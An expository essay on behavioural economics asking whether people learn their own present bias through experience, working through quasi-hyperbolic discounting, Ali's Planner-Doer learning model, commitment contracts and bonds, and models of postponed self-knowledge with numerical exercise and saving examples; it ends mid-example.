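# Whether people learn their own present bias through repeated experience

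## Present bias, naivety and what a person could learn from experience

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now over what happens later. People with present bias make plans they endorse and then act against them when the moment comes. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suppose that virtually everyone would pick the seven hours if asked in February, but that most people would rather put the work off when 1 April arrives.

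People can be wrong about their own present bias. Someone who skipped the gym on half the days last month may still expect to go most days next month. Economists disagree about whether repeated experience corrects such expectations, and the disagreement depends partly on what a person would have to learn.

### The model and its three types

The formal work goes back to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), in which Strotz asked whether a person who had drawn up the best spending plan for the years ahead would stick to it if free to reconsider. In general they would not, even if nothing unexpected happened. A plan survives reconsideration only if the person discounts every future period at one constant rate. Under any other pattern, the relative weight of two dates changes as they come closer, and so the best plan changes too. People who do not recognise this become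 what Strotz called spendthrifts. Those who do can restrict their future choices or settle for the best plan that they will actually follow.

Economists now mostly use a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, borrowed it from a model of how much one generation cares about the next, and applied it to one person's conflict with their own later selves. If u₀ is today's well-being, u₁ tomorrow's and so on, the person today tries to maximise

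u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

The discount factor δ, usually a little below 1, represents ordinary impatience and applies once for every period of delay. Present bias is represented by β, a number below 1 that multiplies every later payoff once, however far off it is. With the values Laibson used to draw his curve, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the weights on today and the next three periods are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. Nearly all the fall comes between now and the next period. Today, a person gives tomorrow and the day after almost equal weight, but when tomorrow arrives, the day after counts only 59% as much as tomorrow.

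*Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) introduced a separate parameter, perceived present bias (β̂), for the β that a person expects their future selves to act on. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β and foresees their lapses exactly. A naive person has β̂ = 1 and expects to behave from tomorrow onwards as they would now like. A partially naive person has β̂ between β and 1, so they expect some present bias but underestimate it.

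A sophisticated person correctly predicts their own present bias but still has the same β and, without a way to commit in advance, may behave no better than a naive person. O'Donoghue and Rabin's earlier paper describes cases in which this awareness makes people worse off. When the reward is immediate and the cost comes later, a person who knows they will give in tomorrow sees less point in holding out today.

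With unpleasant jobs, though, wrong beliefs can do great harm. If a task has a one-off cost and brings a small benefit every day afterwards, a naive person always believes that they will do it tomorrow, so waiting seems to lose them only one day's benefit. Ignoring δ, which hardly matters from one day to the next, the formula in *Choice and Procrastination* implies that a naive person with β = 0.6 does the task only if one day's benefit is at least two thirds of the whole cost. They can therefore put off forever a job whose benefits would cover its cost in two days. The paper also proves that for any degree of naivety, however slight, there is a situation in which the person procrastinates severely. So experience that moved β̂ most of the way towards β would not necessarily remove the harm.

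### A running example

Suppose that a person can exercise once a day. Exercise brings a later health benefit b = 0.8 and an immediate cost c in effort and lost time. The cost varies randomly from day to day, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. This set-up follows an example in *Learning Self-Control* (Ali, 2011). Let δ be 1, β be 0.6 and β̂ be 0.9, so the person is partially naive.

When the person thinks about a day next week, both the cost and the benefit are in the future. β multiplies both, giving β(0.8 − c), which is positive whenever c is below 0.8, so they want to go on 80% of days. On the day itself, the cost is immediate and β shrinks only the benefit. They then go only if c is below 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which happens on 48% of days. When they forecast, they apply the same rule with the β they expect to have, so they predict going if c is below 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or on 72%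 of days.

| | Goes if the cost is below | Share of days | Days per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants, in advance | 0.8 | 80% | 5.6 |
| Forecasts | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 72% | 5.0 |
| Does | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 48% | 3.4 |

The misprediction, the gap between forecast and behaviour, is 24 percentage points. That is three times the self-control problem the person is aware of, which is the 8-point gap between what they want and what they forecast.

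"Wants" here means what the person would choose in advance, though whether to judge from that viewpoint is open to dispute. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, argue for judging welfare this way, which amounts to setting β to 1. Strotz was more doubtful, because he thought of one person over time as many individuals, none with an obvious claim to rule the others. He was still willing to trust people's judgement about their own affairs a couple of years or more ahead.

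### The forecast that never improves

The person in the example gets a lot of evidence. A forecast of 72% means about five visits a week. Someone who goes on 48% of days will reach five visits by luck in about one week out of five, so a single good week proves little. Over four weeks the forecast implies twenty visits, and the chance of making that many is about one in a hundred. After a year the person has forecast about 262 visits and made about 175.

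Yet in the standard model β̂ stays at 0.9 forever, partly because of how O'Donoghue and Rabin defined it. They treat β̂ as a single value that the person holds with complete certainty, and someone who gives every other value a probability of zero cannot shift towards one of them by Bayes' rule, whatever they observe. Their definition of consistent beliefs, in the same paper, also requires that a person's expectation about any given future date be the same at every earlier date. In a footnote they call it central to their analysis that the person does not fully learn their true self-control problem over time. They add that it would also be enough if the person came to see that they have a problem in general but kept underestimating it in each particular case.

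Ali objects that a partially naive person may see their beliefs contradicted in every period. Holding those beliefs fixed then means assuming that the person gets no feedback about past choices or payoffs, which is hard to believe for a weekly habit. In his model, beliefs respond to behaviour, and whether they end up correct depends on the person's circumstances.

Everyday observation points the other way. O'Donoghue and Rabin note in their 2015 article that people seem to predict hundreds of times that they will start a diet, stop smoking or write a report tomorrow, and then do not. Neither ordinary discounting nor sophisticated present bias can produce that pattern. But O'Donoghue and Rabin rely on common experience, and they don't report how often the same person makes the same failed prediction or whether the predictions become more modest with time. Strotz expected some learning, writing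 that a person who keeps abandoning plans "may learn to distrust his future behaviour".

### What there is to learn

Part of the disagreement comes from running together different things that a year of gym visits and missed visits could teach.

The simplest thing a person could learn from experience is how often they go. If they keep a diary, count the days they went and expect next month to resemble the last one, they will correctly forecast 48%, without any theory of why they stay at home on the other days.

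They could also revise their view of the activity, such as how tiring it is, how long it takes or how much good it does, and here experience can mislead them. Suppose the person keeps β̂ at 0.9 but decides that exercise takes more effort than they had thought, with costs running from 0 to 1.5 when the true range is 0 to 1. Their forecast becomes 0.72 ÷ 1.5, or 48%, which is exactly right even though β̂ has not moved. This is misattribution, explaining one's own present-biased behaviour by something else, and it leads to apparent sophistication, in which a person predicts their behaviour correctly with a wrong β̂. They also underestimate how far they fall short. With costs as high as they believe, going is worthwhile on 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or 53%, of days, so they think they fall short by only 5 points when the true shortfall is 32.

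For this to happen, the person must have only a vague idea of how much effort the missed days would have taken. This is plausible, because people don't feel the effort of a workout they skip. In his simplest example, Ali also assumes that the person looks back on what they did but not on how much effort each occasion would have required. He notes that learning is slower when the person has to learn about temptation and payoffs together.

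Learning β itself is harder, because a person can infer it from their attendance only once they have the costs and benefits right. It is also the most useful thing to learn, because it carries over to other decisions. A person who only knows that they go to the gym on 48% of days has learned nothing about whether they will finish a tax return or keep to a savings plan. It is uncertain, though, whether β is the same for all of these. Ali remarks that the strength of temptation probably differs between kinds of decision, and that a person could understand their procrastination well but misjudge how easily they would become addicted to something. In that case, even a correct lesson about β would apply only to decisions similar to the ones the person learned it from.

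### How researchers measure what people believe

β̂ is a belief, and researchers have two usual ways of getting at it. One is to ask for a forecast and pay for accuracy, so that a careless or flattering answer costs the person money. In the running example three numbers would be enough. Actual attendance divided by desired attendance gives β (0.48 ÷ 0.80 = 0.6), and forecast attendance divided by desired attendance gives β̂ (0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.9). The sums come out so neatly because the costs are spread evenly, and a researcher in the field seldom knows how costs are spread.

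Experiments avoid this problem by varying the pay. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, 100 participants chose over seven weeks how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages, sometimes for immediate work and sometimes for later dates. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gave an estimated β of 0.83, a milder bias than the 0.6 in the running example. Their predictions, compared with their later choices, suggested that they understood only 9–18% of their bias. If that share means (1 − β̂) ÷ (1 − β), their β̂ was about 0.97 or 0.98, close to full naivety. By the same measure, the person in the running example understands 25% of their bias.

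Forecasts are an imperfect measuring tool because making one can change the behaviour it predicts. Strotz listed the gratuitous promise as one way people bind themselves, and Ali treats promises that carry a penalty if broken as a partial form of commitment, meaning a choice made in advance that restricts or penalises later choices. A stated forecast can work like a promise, and paying for accuracy adds a financial reason to keep it. Suppose the person in the example is fully sophisticated and is asked whether they will go next Tuesday, with a later reward of 0.1 if the answer turns out right. Without the question they would go with a probability of 48%, so "no" looks like the better bet. If they answer "yes", however, the reward adds to the benefit of going, the cut-off rises to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and they go with a probability of 54%. If they answer "no", the reward counts against going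 and the probability falls to 42%. A person who wants to exercise more will answer "yes". A researcher could mistake this for optimism, even though the person understands themselves perfectly and is using the question to help them exercise. Over many such questions, the forecasts would also look more accurate than the person's unaided predictions are.

The other measure is willingness to pay for commitment. As O'Donoghue and Rabin argued in 1999, only someone who expects to misbehave would pay to have fewer options. A contract that obliges the person to exercise every day yields an average of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30 a day, including the days when going is not worth it. Without the contract, someone who goes whenever the cost is below k gains an average of 0.8k − k²/2 a day. At the true cut-off of 0.48 that is 0.269, so a sophisticated person would give up as much as 0.031 a day for the contract.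 A partially naive person expects a cut-off of 0.72 and therefore a gain of 0.317, so they would want compensation of 0.017 a day before signing.

People switch from accepting the contract to refusing it when β̂ rises above 0.75, so refusal cannot distinguish a person at 0.8 from one who is wholly naive. Refusal may also have little to do with naivety. Strotz thought people do not bind themselves more often because they cannot foresee their future tastes and opportunities, and so will give something up to keep their options open.

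Accepting a commitment is also ambiguous evidence of whether people know their own present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) give the example of people who keep buying snacks in small packets at a higher price per gram. They may know what a large packet would lead to, but the behaviour fits equally well with predicting, each time, that they will not want many. Pensions and other assets that are hard to cash in usually pay a premium, so a naive saver may choose them for the return alone. In a lecture on the subject, Laibson (2018) adds that naive people may come to choose commitment because of how things turned out before, without forecasting their own behaviour. Someone who notices that the months with a training partner went better may look for one again and still have β̂ = 1.

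These difficulties help explain why O'Donoghue and Rabin judged in 2015 that economists had done better at estimating β and δ than naivety. The evidence tended to show that people had some sophistication, or some naivety, but not how much.

### Why a value learner needs an assumption about β̂

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person wants from their behaviour. It needs an observation model, an assumption about how the person's wants and beliefs produce their choices, because very different wants can produce the same behaviour. Attendance of 48% fits a benefit of 0.8 with β = 0.6, but it also fits a benefit of 0.48 with no present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin made the same point to economists in *Choice and Procrastination*, where they argued that seeing someone never do a task reveals little about whether they would prefer to do it. The person's belief about their own bias,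 β̂, affects only choices that depend on what they expect to do later, such as whether to sign the contract. On the day itself, they just weigh the effort of going against 0.48. If the log shows 48% attendance and a refusal to sign, a system that assumes people are sophisticated can fit both facts only with a benefit below 0.74 and a β above 0.65, so it underestimates how much the person wants to exercise. A system that allows for a β̂ of 0.9 can keep the benefit at 0.8. Suppose a year of missed visits then lowers the person's β̂ to 0.7, so that they sign. A system that still holds β̂ at 0.9 will mistake the signature for a change in what they want from exercise, when only their expectations of themselves have changed.

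## The case that experience corrects people's beliefs about their self-control

Ali gives the most developed argument that people learn their own present bias. He finds that people who learn from their own behaviour can end up making the choices a sophisticated person would make, depending on which commitments are available. Someone who can restrict themselves a little and keep some freedom ends up choosing as if they knew their own weakness, even if they never set out to learn about it. If the only options are complete freedom and complete restriction, some people stop learning too soon and end up underestimating their self-control.

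### A Planner who watches a Doer

Ali models a person as two selves, as several economists had done before him. The Planner has no present bias and decides before each occasion whether to commit. The Doer then acts, giving too little weight to the future. It also ignores what the Planner will learn from its behaviour, so it never behaves well to influence the Planner's beliefs. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures the Doer's self-control and plays the role of β. In the exercise example, with a benefit b of 0.8, the Doer exercises whenever the day's cost is below θb.

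The Planner does not know θ. Unlike O'Donoghue and Rabin's partially naive person, who is certain of one value, the Planner assigns probabilities to several values and updates them by Bayes' rule after seeing what the Doer does.

Ali separated the Planner from the Doer for a technical reason. In the quasi-hyperbolic model of saving, a person's successive selves can behave in many mutually consistent ways even when all of them know β, so it is unclear which behavior learning should lead to. The Planner–Doer model usually has a single solution when the Planner knows θ, which removes this ambiguity. The drawback is that the Planner has no present bias of its own, so it never puts off learning.

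### Two possible Doers

Suppose the Doer is either weak, with θ = 0.6, or strong, with θ = 0.9. Each morning, before the day's cost is known, the Planner either signs a contract that forces the person to exercise or leaves the Doer free to choose. The average gains are the same as in the earlier calculation, with cut-offs of 0.48 for the weak Doer and 0.72 for the strong one.

| | Weak Doer (θ = 0.6) | Strong Doer (θ = 0.9) |
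|---|---|---|
| Share of days the Doer goes, if free | 48% | 72% |
| Average daily gain, if free | 0.269 | 0.317 |
| Average daily gain, under contract | 0.300 | 0.300 |

A Planner who knew θ would sign for the weak Doer and leave the strong one free, because the benefit, 0.8, lies between 1/(2 − 0.6) = 0.71 and 1/(2 − 0.9) = 0.91. If the benefit were outside that range, the Planner would make the same choice for both Doers and would gain nothing from learning which one they had.

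Let μ be the probability the Planner gives to the strong Doer. Leaving the Doer free is worth 0.269 + 0.048μ, which is more than the contract is worth if μ is above 0.65. Suppose the Planner starts with μ at 0.9 and, for now, ignores the value of learning. The Planner then leaves the Doer free and expects to exercise on about 70% of days.

A weak Doer skips on 52% of days and a strong one on 28%, so each skipped day multiplies the odds that the Doer is strong by 0.28/0.52, or 0.54. Each visit multiplies them by 0.72/0.48, or 1.5. The odds start at 9 to 1. One skipped day lowers μ, the probability that the Doer is strong, to 0.83. A second in a row lowers it to 0.72 and a third to 0.58, at which point the Planner signs the contract.

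After that, μ stays at 0.58. Under the contract the person goes every day whichever Doer they have, so the Planner learns nothing and the contract still looks better.

A Planner who cares about the future will tolerate more skipped days, because what they learn now improves their later choices. At μ = 0.58, leaving the Doer free lowers the expected payoff by only 0.003 a day. If the Doer turned out to be weak, a month of freedom would lower the payoff by 0.94, an amount that a strong Doer left free would gain in 56 days. The threshold for signing therefore falls below 0.65, but Ali proves that it stays above zero as long as the Planner discounts the future at all.

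### Why optimism dies out and pessimism can last

A Planner who is too optimistic about the Doer's self-control leaves the Doer free to choose, and those choices keep providing evidence. If the Doer is weak, the evidence tends to lower μ, and Ali proves that the Planner eventually commits with probability 1. With the numbers above and a starting belief of 0.9, this takes about two weeks on average.

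A Planner who is too pessimistic commits, and then gets no more evidence about the Doer's self-control. If the Doer is strong, μ tends to rise, but an unlucky run early on can push it below the threshold of 0.65 first. Ali's online appendix gives a lower bound on the chance of this, which is the chance that the person starts with just enough skipped days in a row. Here three are enough, so the bound is 0.28³, or about 2%. Many other sequences, such as four skipped days mixed with two visits, also take μ below 0.65, and they bring the total chance to about 16%. If the Planner were patient enough to lower the threshold to 0.3, the chance would be at most 5%.

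So about one in six impatient Planners with a strong Doer would stay under contract for good, exercising even on days when the cost exceeds the benefit. With these numbers, μ is between 0.50 and 0.65 when they sign, so they still think the strong Doer is more likely, but they aren't confident enough to risk going without a contract.

Ali links this overcommitment to an idea from psychology that rigid habits and compulsions can grow out of a false belief that one would otherwise lose control. He also suggests a way to detect overcommitment. Someone who prefers a partial commitment to every complete one must have learned enough, because they still see themselves make choices. Someone who prefers complete commitment may or may not have. If a temporary subsidy for trying a less restrictive option permanently changes their choices, they had stopped learning too early. Suppose someone paid the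 Planner stuck at 0.58 to go without the contract for two weeks. With a strong Doer, a typical result would be ten visits in the fourteen days. That would raise μ to 0.87, and the Planner would not sign again. The test works only if nothing else has changed in the meantime, such as a habit forming.

Most of the evidence on self-control seems to show the opposite error, too much optimism. People hold monthly gym memberships, for example, when paying per visit would cost less. Ali replies that people may start out optimistic and learn slowly, and that the best-known gym study followed first-time members. He adds that a patient person who is still learning has good reason to delay cancelling, so patience and naivety are hard to tell apart in the short run. This defends the theory against data on beginners, but it doesn't explain people who have made the same wrong forecast for years, if such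 people are common. Excess optimism lasts about two weeks in the example.

### The condition for learning to succeed

The trap exists because the contract has the same effect on both Doers. Ali's general condition for avoiding the trap, full commitment distinguishability, concerns what a Planner who already knew θ would do, so an economist can check it without working out how beliefs change over time.

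Some Doers may be so weak that the Planner can do no better than to force the same action on them every time. Call the set of such types Θ̂. For any type θ, let Ĉ(θ) be the set of commitments that would make that Doer take this action in practically all circumstances. The condition is that, for almost every θ̂ in Θ̂ and every θ outside it,

Ĉ(θ̂) ⊄ Ĉ(θ).

The condition is that, for each Doer who needs complete restriction and each Doer who does not, some commitment completely restricts the first and leaves the second some room. A Planner who uses that commitment loses nothing if the Doer is weak, and learns that the Doer is not weak if that is the case. The exercise contract fails this condition. Θ̂ contains only the weak Doer, and the contract is the only commitment that makes the weak Doer exercise every day, but it makes the strong Doer exercise every day too.

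Ali proves the result for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to exercise, and for choices of an amount, such as how much to save. If the condition holds, the Planner's gains eventually match those of a Planner who knew θ from the start, as long as the Planner's initial beliefs don't rule out any possible type. This is true however patient the Planner is, even if they would never give up anything in order to learn. If the condition fails, any Planner who is less than perfectly patient can stop learning too early under some initial beliefs. The resulting loss shrinks towards zero as the Planner approaches perfect patience.

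Extra options do not always help. In one of Ali's examples, the benefit is 0.75, θ can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the Planner can offer the Doer an on-the-day incentive worth 0.75. Doers with θ above 1/3 then go every day, while weaker ones skip the hardest days. The condition holds, because every type outside Θ̂ still has some freedom. If the Planner can also offer a small incentive worth 0.1875, Doers above 5/12 do better with that one, since it lets them skip hard days, but those between 1/3 and 5/12 are still better off going every day. Any incentive strong enough to make this middle group go every day also makes the stronger group go every day, so a Planner who wrongly thinks their Doer is in the middle group may never find out.

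### A bond, and who keeps the money

Ali's remedy for the exercise problem is a bond. The Planner pays an amount L in advance and gets a prize x back if the Doer goes. The Doer goes if θb + x exceeds the cost. Setting x = (1 − θ)b makes the Doer go exactly when the Planner wants, and setting L = (1 − θ)b² makes the bond a fair bet, so the Planner gets the money back on average. For the weak Doer, the prize is 0.32 and the payment is 0.256. The Doer goes on 80% of days, and the daily gain is 0.32, which is higher than under either freedom or the contract.

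The bond also helps the Planner learn whether the Doer is weak or strong. Suppose a Planner at μ = 0.58 buys the bond designed for the weak Doer. A strong Doer will go every day, because 0.72 + 0.32 is more than the highest possible cost. Leaving the money aside, the Planner gains 0.32 with the weak Doer and 0.30 with the strong one, so the bond is never worse than the contract. A single skipped day proves that the Doer is weak. Ten visits in a row raise μ to 0.93, and the Planner can then switch to the smaller bond that suits a strong Doer.

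This depends on the person getting the money back. Christensen (2018), in *Time-Inconsistency, Commitment, and Learning*, objects that many real commitments impose a penalty that the person loses, such as a payment to a third party through the website stickK or embarrassment in front of friends. In the exercise example, a fee k lost on every skipped day changes the gain with a weak Doer to 0.269 − 0.2k + k²/2. The gain falls until k reaches 0.2, then rises to 0.30 at k = 0.52, where the Doer never skips. A fee of 0.32, the size of the ideal prize, gives only 0.256, which is worse than no commitment. The best choice is always either no fee or one high enough to force every visit, so the Planner is left with the two options that created the trap. Christensen finds more generally that partial commitment of this kind is rarely worthwhile, even for someone who knows their present bias exactly.

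Learning can also end differently in her version. A person may be so present-biased that they would never do the task if left free, so they learn nothing from being free. If the task is also too burdensome on average to be worth doing every time, a pessimistic Planner ends up making no commitment and learns nothing more. A person who makes no commitment may therefore have given up rather than be overconfident.

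### Why saving is different

In Ali's main application, a person decides each period how much of their wealth to spend. The need for money varies, and the Doer always wants to spend more than the Planner does. The Planner can put part of the wealth into assets that the Doer cannot touch. Economists who study this problem have nearly always assumed that people are sophisticated, and Ali wanted to know whether experience would make them so.

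Suppose first that the Planner had to fix one saving rate for all circumstances. The best choice is ŝ = δ^(1/σ) R^((1−σ)/σ), where R is the return on savings and σ measures aversion to risk. If σ is 1, this is simply δ, so a Planner with δ = 0.95 a year would lock away 95% of their wealth and leave 5% to spend. Doers with the least self-control want to spend more than 5% even in the years when they need money least, so they hit the limit every year. Ali shows that this fixed rate is the best the Planner can do for them. A Doer with more self-control sometimes spends less than the limit.

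The same lock therefore restricts the weakest Doers completely and leaves the others some room, as the condition requires. If the Planner sees unspent money, they learn that they can lock away less. They need to remember only how much they spent, not how badly they needed the money. Whatever their initial beliefs and patience, they eventually lock away the same share as someone who forecasts their own temptation perfectly.

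This justifies treating experienced savers as if they were sophisticated, but only in how they commit. A Planner whose Doer hits the limit every year never learns whether θ is 0.3 or 0.5, and doesn't need to for this decision. Not knowing could matter for other decisions, such as whether to trust themselves with a credit card. Ali's theorem also doesn't establish how long the learning takes, and he notes that mistakes made while learning reduce the Planner's later wealth. If the Planner can also fix spending at an exact amount, his proof requires σ to be at least 1.

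Ali also applies his model to willpower, which he treats as effort the Planner exerts to push the Doer into acting. If pushing takes little enough effort with every type of Doer the Planner thinks possible, the Planner never wants a binding contract and learns how much willpower to use. This result assumes that the Planner gets some signal of how easily each push succeeded. If some of the possible Doers are too hard to push, the contract becomes attractive, and the Planner can again commit and stop learning.

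### How much the premises matter

In Ali's model, the Planner updates correctly and without effort whenever the Doer is free to choose. Some evidence supports this seemingly strong assumption. In the experiment reported in *Learning about One's Self*, participants chose how much work to do on two dates and forecast their choices beforehand. They were present-biased and at first naive about it, and they learned from the first date as Bayes' rule prescribes.

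The premise that the Planner gives the truth some probability from the start is more fragile. Suppose that the Doer is weak, at 0.6, but the Planner considers only 0.8 and 0.9 possible. Actual attendance is 48%, which is closer to the 64% that 0.8 implies than to the 72% that 0.9 implies, so the Planner becomes nearly certain of 0.8. With a Doer at 0.8, freedom is worth 0.307, more than the contract, so the Planner leaves the Doer free forever and keeps forecasting 64%. The asymmetry disappears because excess optimism lasts in this case. Even full commitment distinguishability can't correct the beliefs of a Planner who has ruled out the truth, and Ali has to assume a "grain of truth" in the Planner's beliefs when he extends the result to settled states.

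Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack start from the opposite premise in *Misinterpreting Yourself* (2025), that people are certain of a flattering but false view of their own motives. They point out that adults have had plenty of chances to learn about themselves, so any false belief that remains must be stubborn. In their model, a person attributes bad behaviour to the wrong cause, for instance by deciding that smoking must be more enjoyable than they had thought. Both premises are assumptions about what a person is willing to consider, so proofs based on them cannot settle which is right.

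Ali also assumes that the Planner knows the direction of temptation. The Doer may spend too much or exercise too little, but never the reverse. This is a reasonable assumption about present bias, but it gives the person part of the self-knowledge they are supposed to be acquiring. The savings result also relies partly on this assumption. Leaving the Doer free to save more than the minimum is harmless only because the Doer never saves more than the Planner would want. If the Planner suspected that they might also save too much, that freedom could do harm, and the Planner could no longer learn without that risk.

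The Doer's type never changes in the model, so old evidence is as informative as new evidence. In the exercise example, correcting an optimist takes about fifteen occasions, and self-control probably doesn't change much in two weeks. For a yearly task such as a tax return, fifteen occasions take fifteen years, during which self-control could change. Someone under a permanent contract would have no way of noticing if their self-control improved.

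The argument also relies on the Planner remembering every choice. If a person with a weak Doer remembers all their visits but only half of the days they skipped, and treats this as the full record, they will think they went on 65% of days. A rate above about 60% is more likely with the strong Doer than the weak one, so each month of poor attendance makes the Planner more confident of their self-control.

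### When the costs are unknown too

So far the Planner has known how costly exercise tends to be and has had to learn only about the Doer. Ali thinks it unrealistic that someone would be unsure of their self-control yet know everything about the costs and benefits of their choices. He therefore supposes that all the costs might be higher than the Planner thinks. In the running example, the costs would range either from 0 to 1 or from 0.24 to 1.24. A weak Doer facing the lower costs goes on 48% of days. So does a strong Doer facing the higher costs, because 0.72 − 0.24 is 0.48. If the Planner sees only attendance, no number of observations can distinguish these two cases.

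The Planner's choice then depends on their initial beliefs. Suppose the Doer is weak and costs are low, the one case in which the contract is best. Attendance eventually rules out every combination except this one and a strong Doer with high costs. If the Planner then gives the second combination a probability above 0.25, they leave the Doer free for ever. A Planner who started with a probability of 0.9 on the strong Doer will do so even if they gave high costs only a 4% chance. This is the only case in Ali's paper in which a person whose beliefs include the truth can go on committing too little for ever, and their forecast of 48% will be exactly right throughout.

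The result holds only if the Planner never learns anything about the costs. Any informative signal, however noisy, would eventually reveal them, and the ordinary result would return. This could happen quickly with exercise. If the person notices how much effort each visit takes, the first visit with a cost below 0.24 rules out the higher range, and a weak Doer makes such a visit on about one day in four. The effects of smoking or saving too little take years to show, and Ali expects people to learn slowly about their self-control in such cases.

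## The case that people avoid, postpone or forget the evidence

Ali's Planner learns automatically from every visit and every skipped day. Other economists doubt that people learn about themselves so easily. Thinking honestly about one's record takes time and may be unpleasant, so a person with present bias can put it off. Some people may have good reasons not to want to know about their bias, and others may notice the evidence and then forget it.

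### Putting off the moment of reflection

Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, study a person with one job to do, such as setting up a savings portfolio. The job has an immediate cost c and brings a benefit b one period later. The person is either present-biased or unbiased, and initially assigns probability q to being unbiased in future. For a biased person, a higher q means more naivety.

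In each period the person can learn their type, work on the job, or do neither. Learning is perfect and permanent, but it takes up the whole period, even if its cost m is zero. In the simplest version, they must learn their type before they can do the job. Someone who has not learned their type keeps the belief q, whatever they have done so far.

A biased person may then postpone learning for two reasons. First, someone who learns today can do the job tomorrow, but a biased person may prefer to do it the day after. Second, they believe they will probably be unbiased tomorrow and will then learn without hesitation, so waiting seems to cause only the short delay they want. The same reasoning applies the next day, so they may postpone learning again.

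In the paper's numerical example, learning is free, the job costs 1 and the benefit is slightly more than 1.5. The biased person gives a payoff t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t/2). This is hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

| When the person does the job | Weight on the cost | Weight on the benefit | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 0.667 | just above 0 |
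| Next period | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| In two periods | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.100 |

Suppose first that there is a deadline. With two periods left, someone who has not learned will learn now, because otherwise they lose the chance to do the job. With three periods left, a biased person knows that if they wait, they will do the job in the last period, which they value at 0.100. Learning now would probably mean doing it one period sooner, which they value at only 0.083. They therefore wait, and their expectations are correct.

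In earlier periods, learning now is worth at most 0.083q + 0.100(1 − q) to them, where q is the probability they assign to having self-control in the future. They think waiting is worth at least 0.100q, because with probability q they expect to learn in the next period and do the job in the one after. Waiting therefore looks better if q is above 6/7, or about 86%. A biased person this confident mistakenly keeps postponing and does the job at the last possible moment.

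Without a deadline, the person may never learn. If they expect to do the job straight after learning, learning now is worth 0.083 and waiting is worth 0.100q, so they wait whenever q is above 5/6. Christensen and Murooka show that other patterns of behaviour are possible at moderate values of q, but if q is close enough to 1, the only outcome is that the person never learns. They then miss a job that they would think worth doing even today.

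The harm can be greater when there is a choice of jobs. In the paper's example, someone is deciding between university and an apprenticeship. Suppose that, with the same discounting, the degree costs 1 and brings 1.4, while the apprenticeship costs nothing and brings 0.05. A biased person would never get through the degree, because its value would be −0.07 when the time came. If they knew this, they would take the apprenticeship. Choosing also takes a period, but they can imagine learning whether they are biased next period, enrolling the period after and then doing the degree, which is worth 0.067 to them today. If they are more than 75% sure that they will be unbiased, they prefer this to learning now or taking the apprenticeship, and they end up with neither qualification. In a revised version, Christensen and Murooka (2020) describe this as an explanation of why people pursue implausible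 dreams when they have better alternatives.

### The conditions the result needs

If learning is free, the result depends on conflict between the person's future selves. In the example, today's self would rather do the job in two periods than in one, and next period's self will want to delay it again. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the standard model of present bias, produces no such conflict, so it gives no reason to postpone free learning. β reduces the value of all future periods equally, so doing the job in two periods differs from doing it in one only by an extra factor of δ. A person who thinks the job worthwhile wants to do it next period, and so learns now.

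Even under hyperbolic discounting, free learning is worth postponing only for some jobs. With the weights in the example, the job's benefit must be between 1.5 and 1.67 times its cost. If the benefit is lower, a biased person would not do the job even if they knew their type. If it is higher, they would rather do the job next period than later. The range is never wider than about 0.17 times the cost, however steep or gentle the discounting.

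A small cost of learning makes the result much more general. Suppose that β is 0.6, δ is just below 1, the job costs 1 and brings 2, and learning costs 0.05 in time or discomfort. Learning now is worth 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. Learning next period would be worth about 0.57 if the person were sure to do it, because β reduces the later cost of learning to 0.03. If they think they will do it with probability q, they wait when q is above about 0.965. That is a high level of confidence, but anyone that naive would give up a job worth 0.60 to avoid a cost of 0.05.

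The result also fails if the person can commit to learning later. Anyone in this model would agree to that today, because doing the job eventually is better than never doing it. Booking a yearly meeting with a financial adviser is one such commitment. Christensen and Murooka therefore present their result as a complement to Ali's, which requires flexible commitments as well as automatic updating.

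### Learning about ability instead of self-control

People may be unsure of their ability as well as their self-control. Christensen and Murooka add a free chance to find out one's ability at the start. Ability determines how much benefit the job brings, and the job is not worth doing for someone with low ability. A naive person wants to know their ability because they expect to act on the answer. If they find that it is high, they may put off learning about their self-control and never do the job. Christensen and Murooka call this misdirected learning, and claim that the person would have been better off not finding out their ability, because they would then have learned about their self-control and finished the job.

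The claim that they would have been better off does not follow from the conditions in the 2019 version. It requires someone who would learn about their self-control at once if they expected average ability, but postpone doing so after discovering high ability. In the model, high ability raises the benefit and leaves the cost unchanged, and a larger benefit makes waiting less attractive. With the weights above, waiting is attractive only if the benefit is below 1.67 times the cost, so anyone who would not wait with average ability would not wait with high ability either. The argument could work if people who discovered a talent took on harder jobs. The weaker claim, that a naive person may study their ability and neglect their self-control, does not depend on this.

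### When not knowing helps

Some older work treats ignorance as useful to people with present bias. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) model someone choosing how much to consume of a good that affects their later welfare. The person doesn't know how large the effect is, but can find out gradually and for free. If they can't commit to future choices, they may stop learning before they know the answer. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every outcome in which the person stops early is better for them than learning everything. For example, someone who avoids cigarettes because they think smoking is very dangerous might start if they learned that the risk was slightly smaller.

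Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), apply the idea to people's beliefs about their own ability. Suppose a project takes effort worth 3 tomorrow and yields 10 later if it succeeds. With β at 0.6 and δ at 1, a person will start tomorrow only if they think the chance of success is above 50%. Today, they would like to start tomorrow if it is above 30%. Their ability makes the chance 20%, 45% or 90%, and they think each is equally likely.

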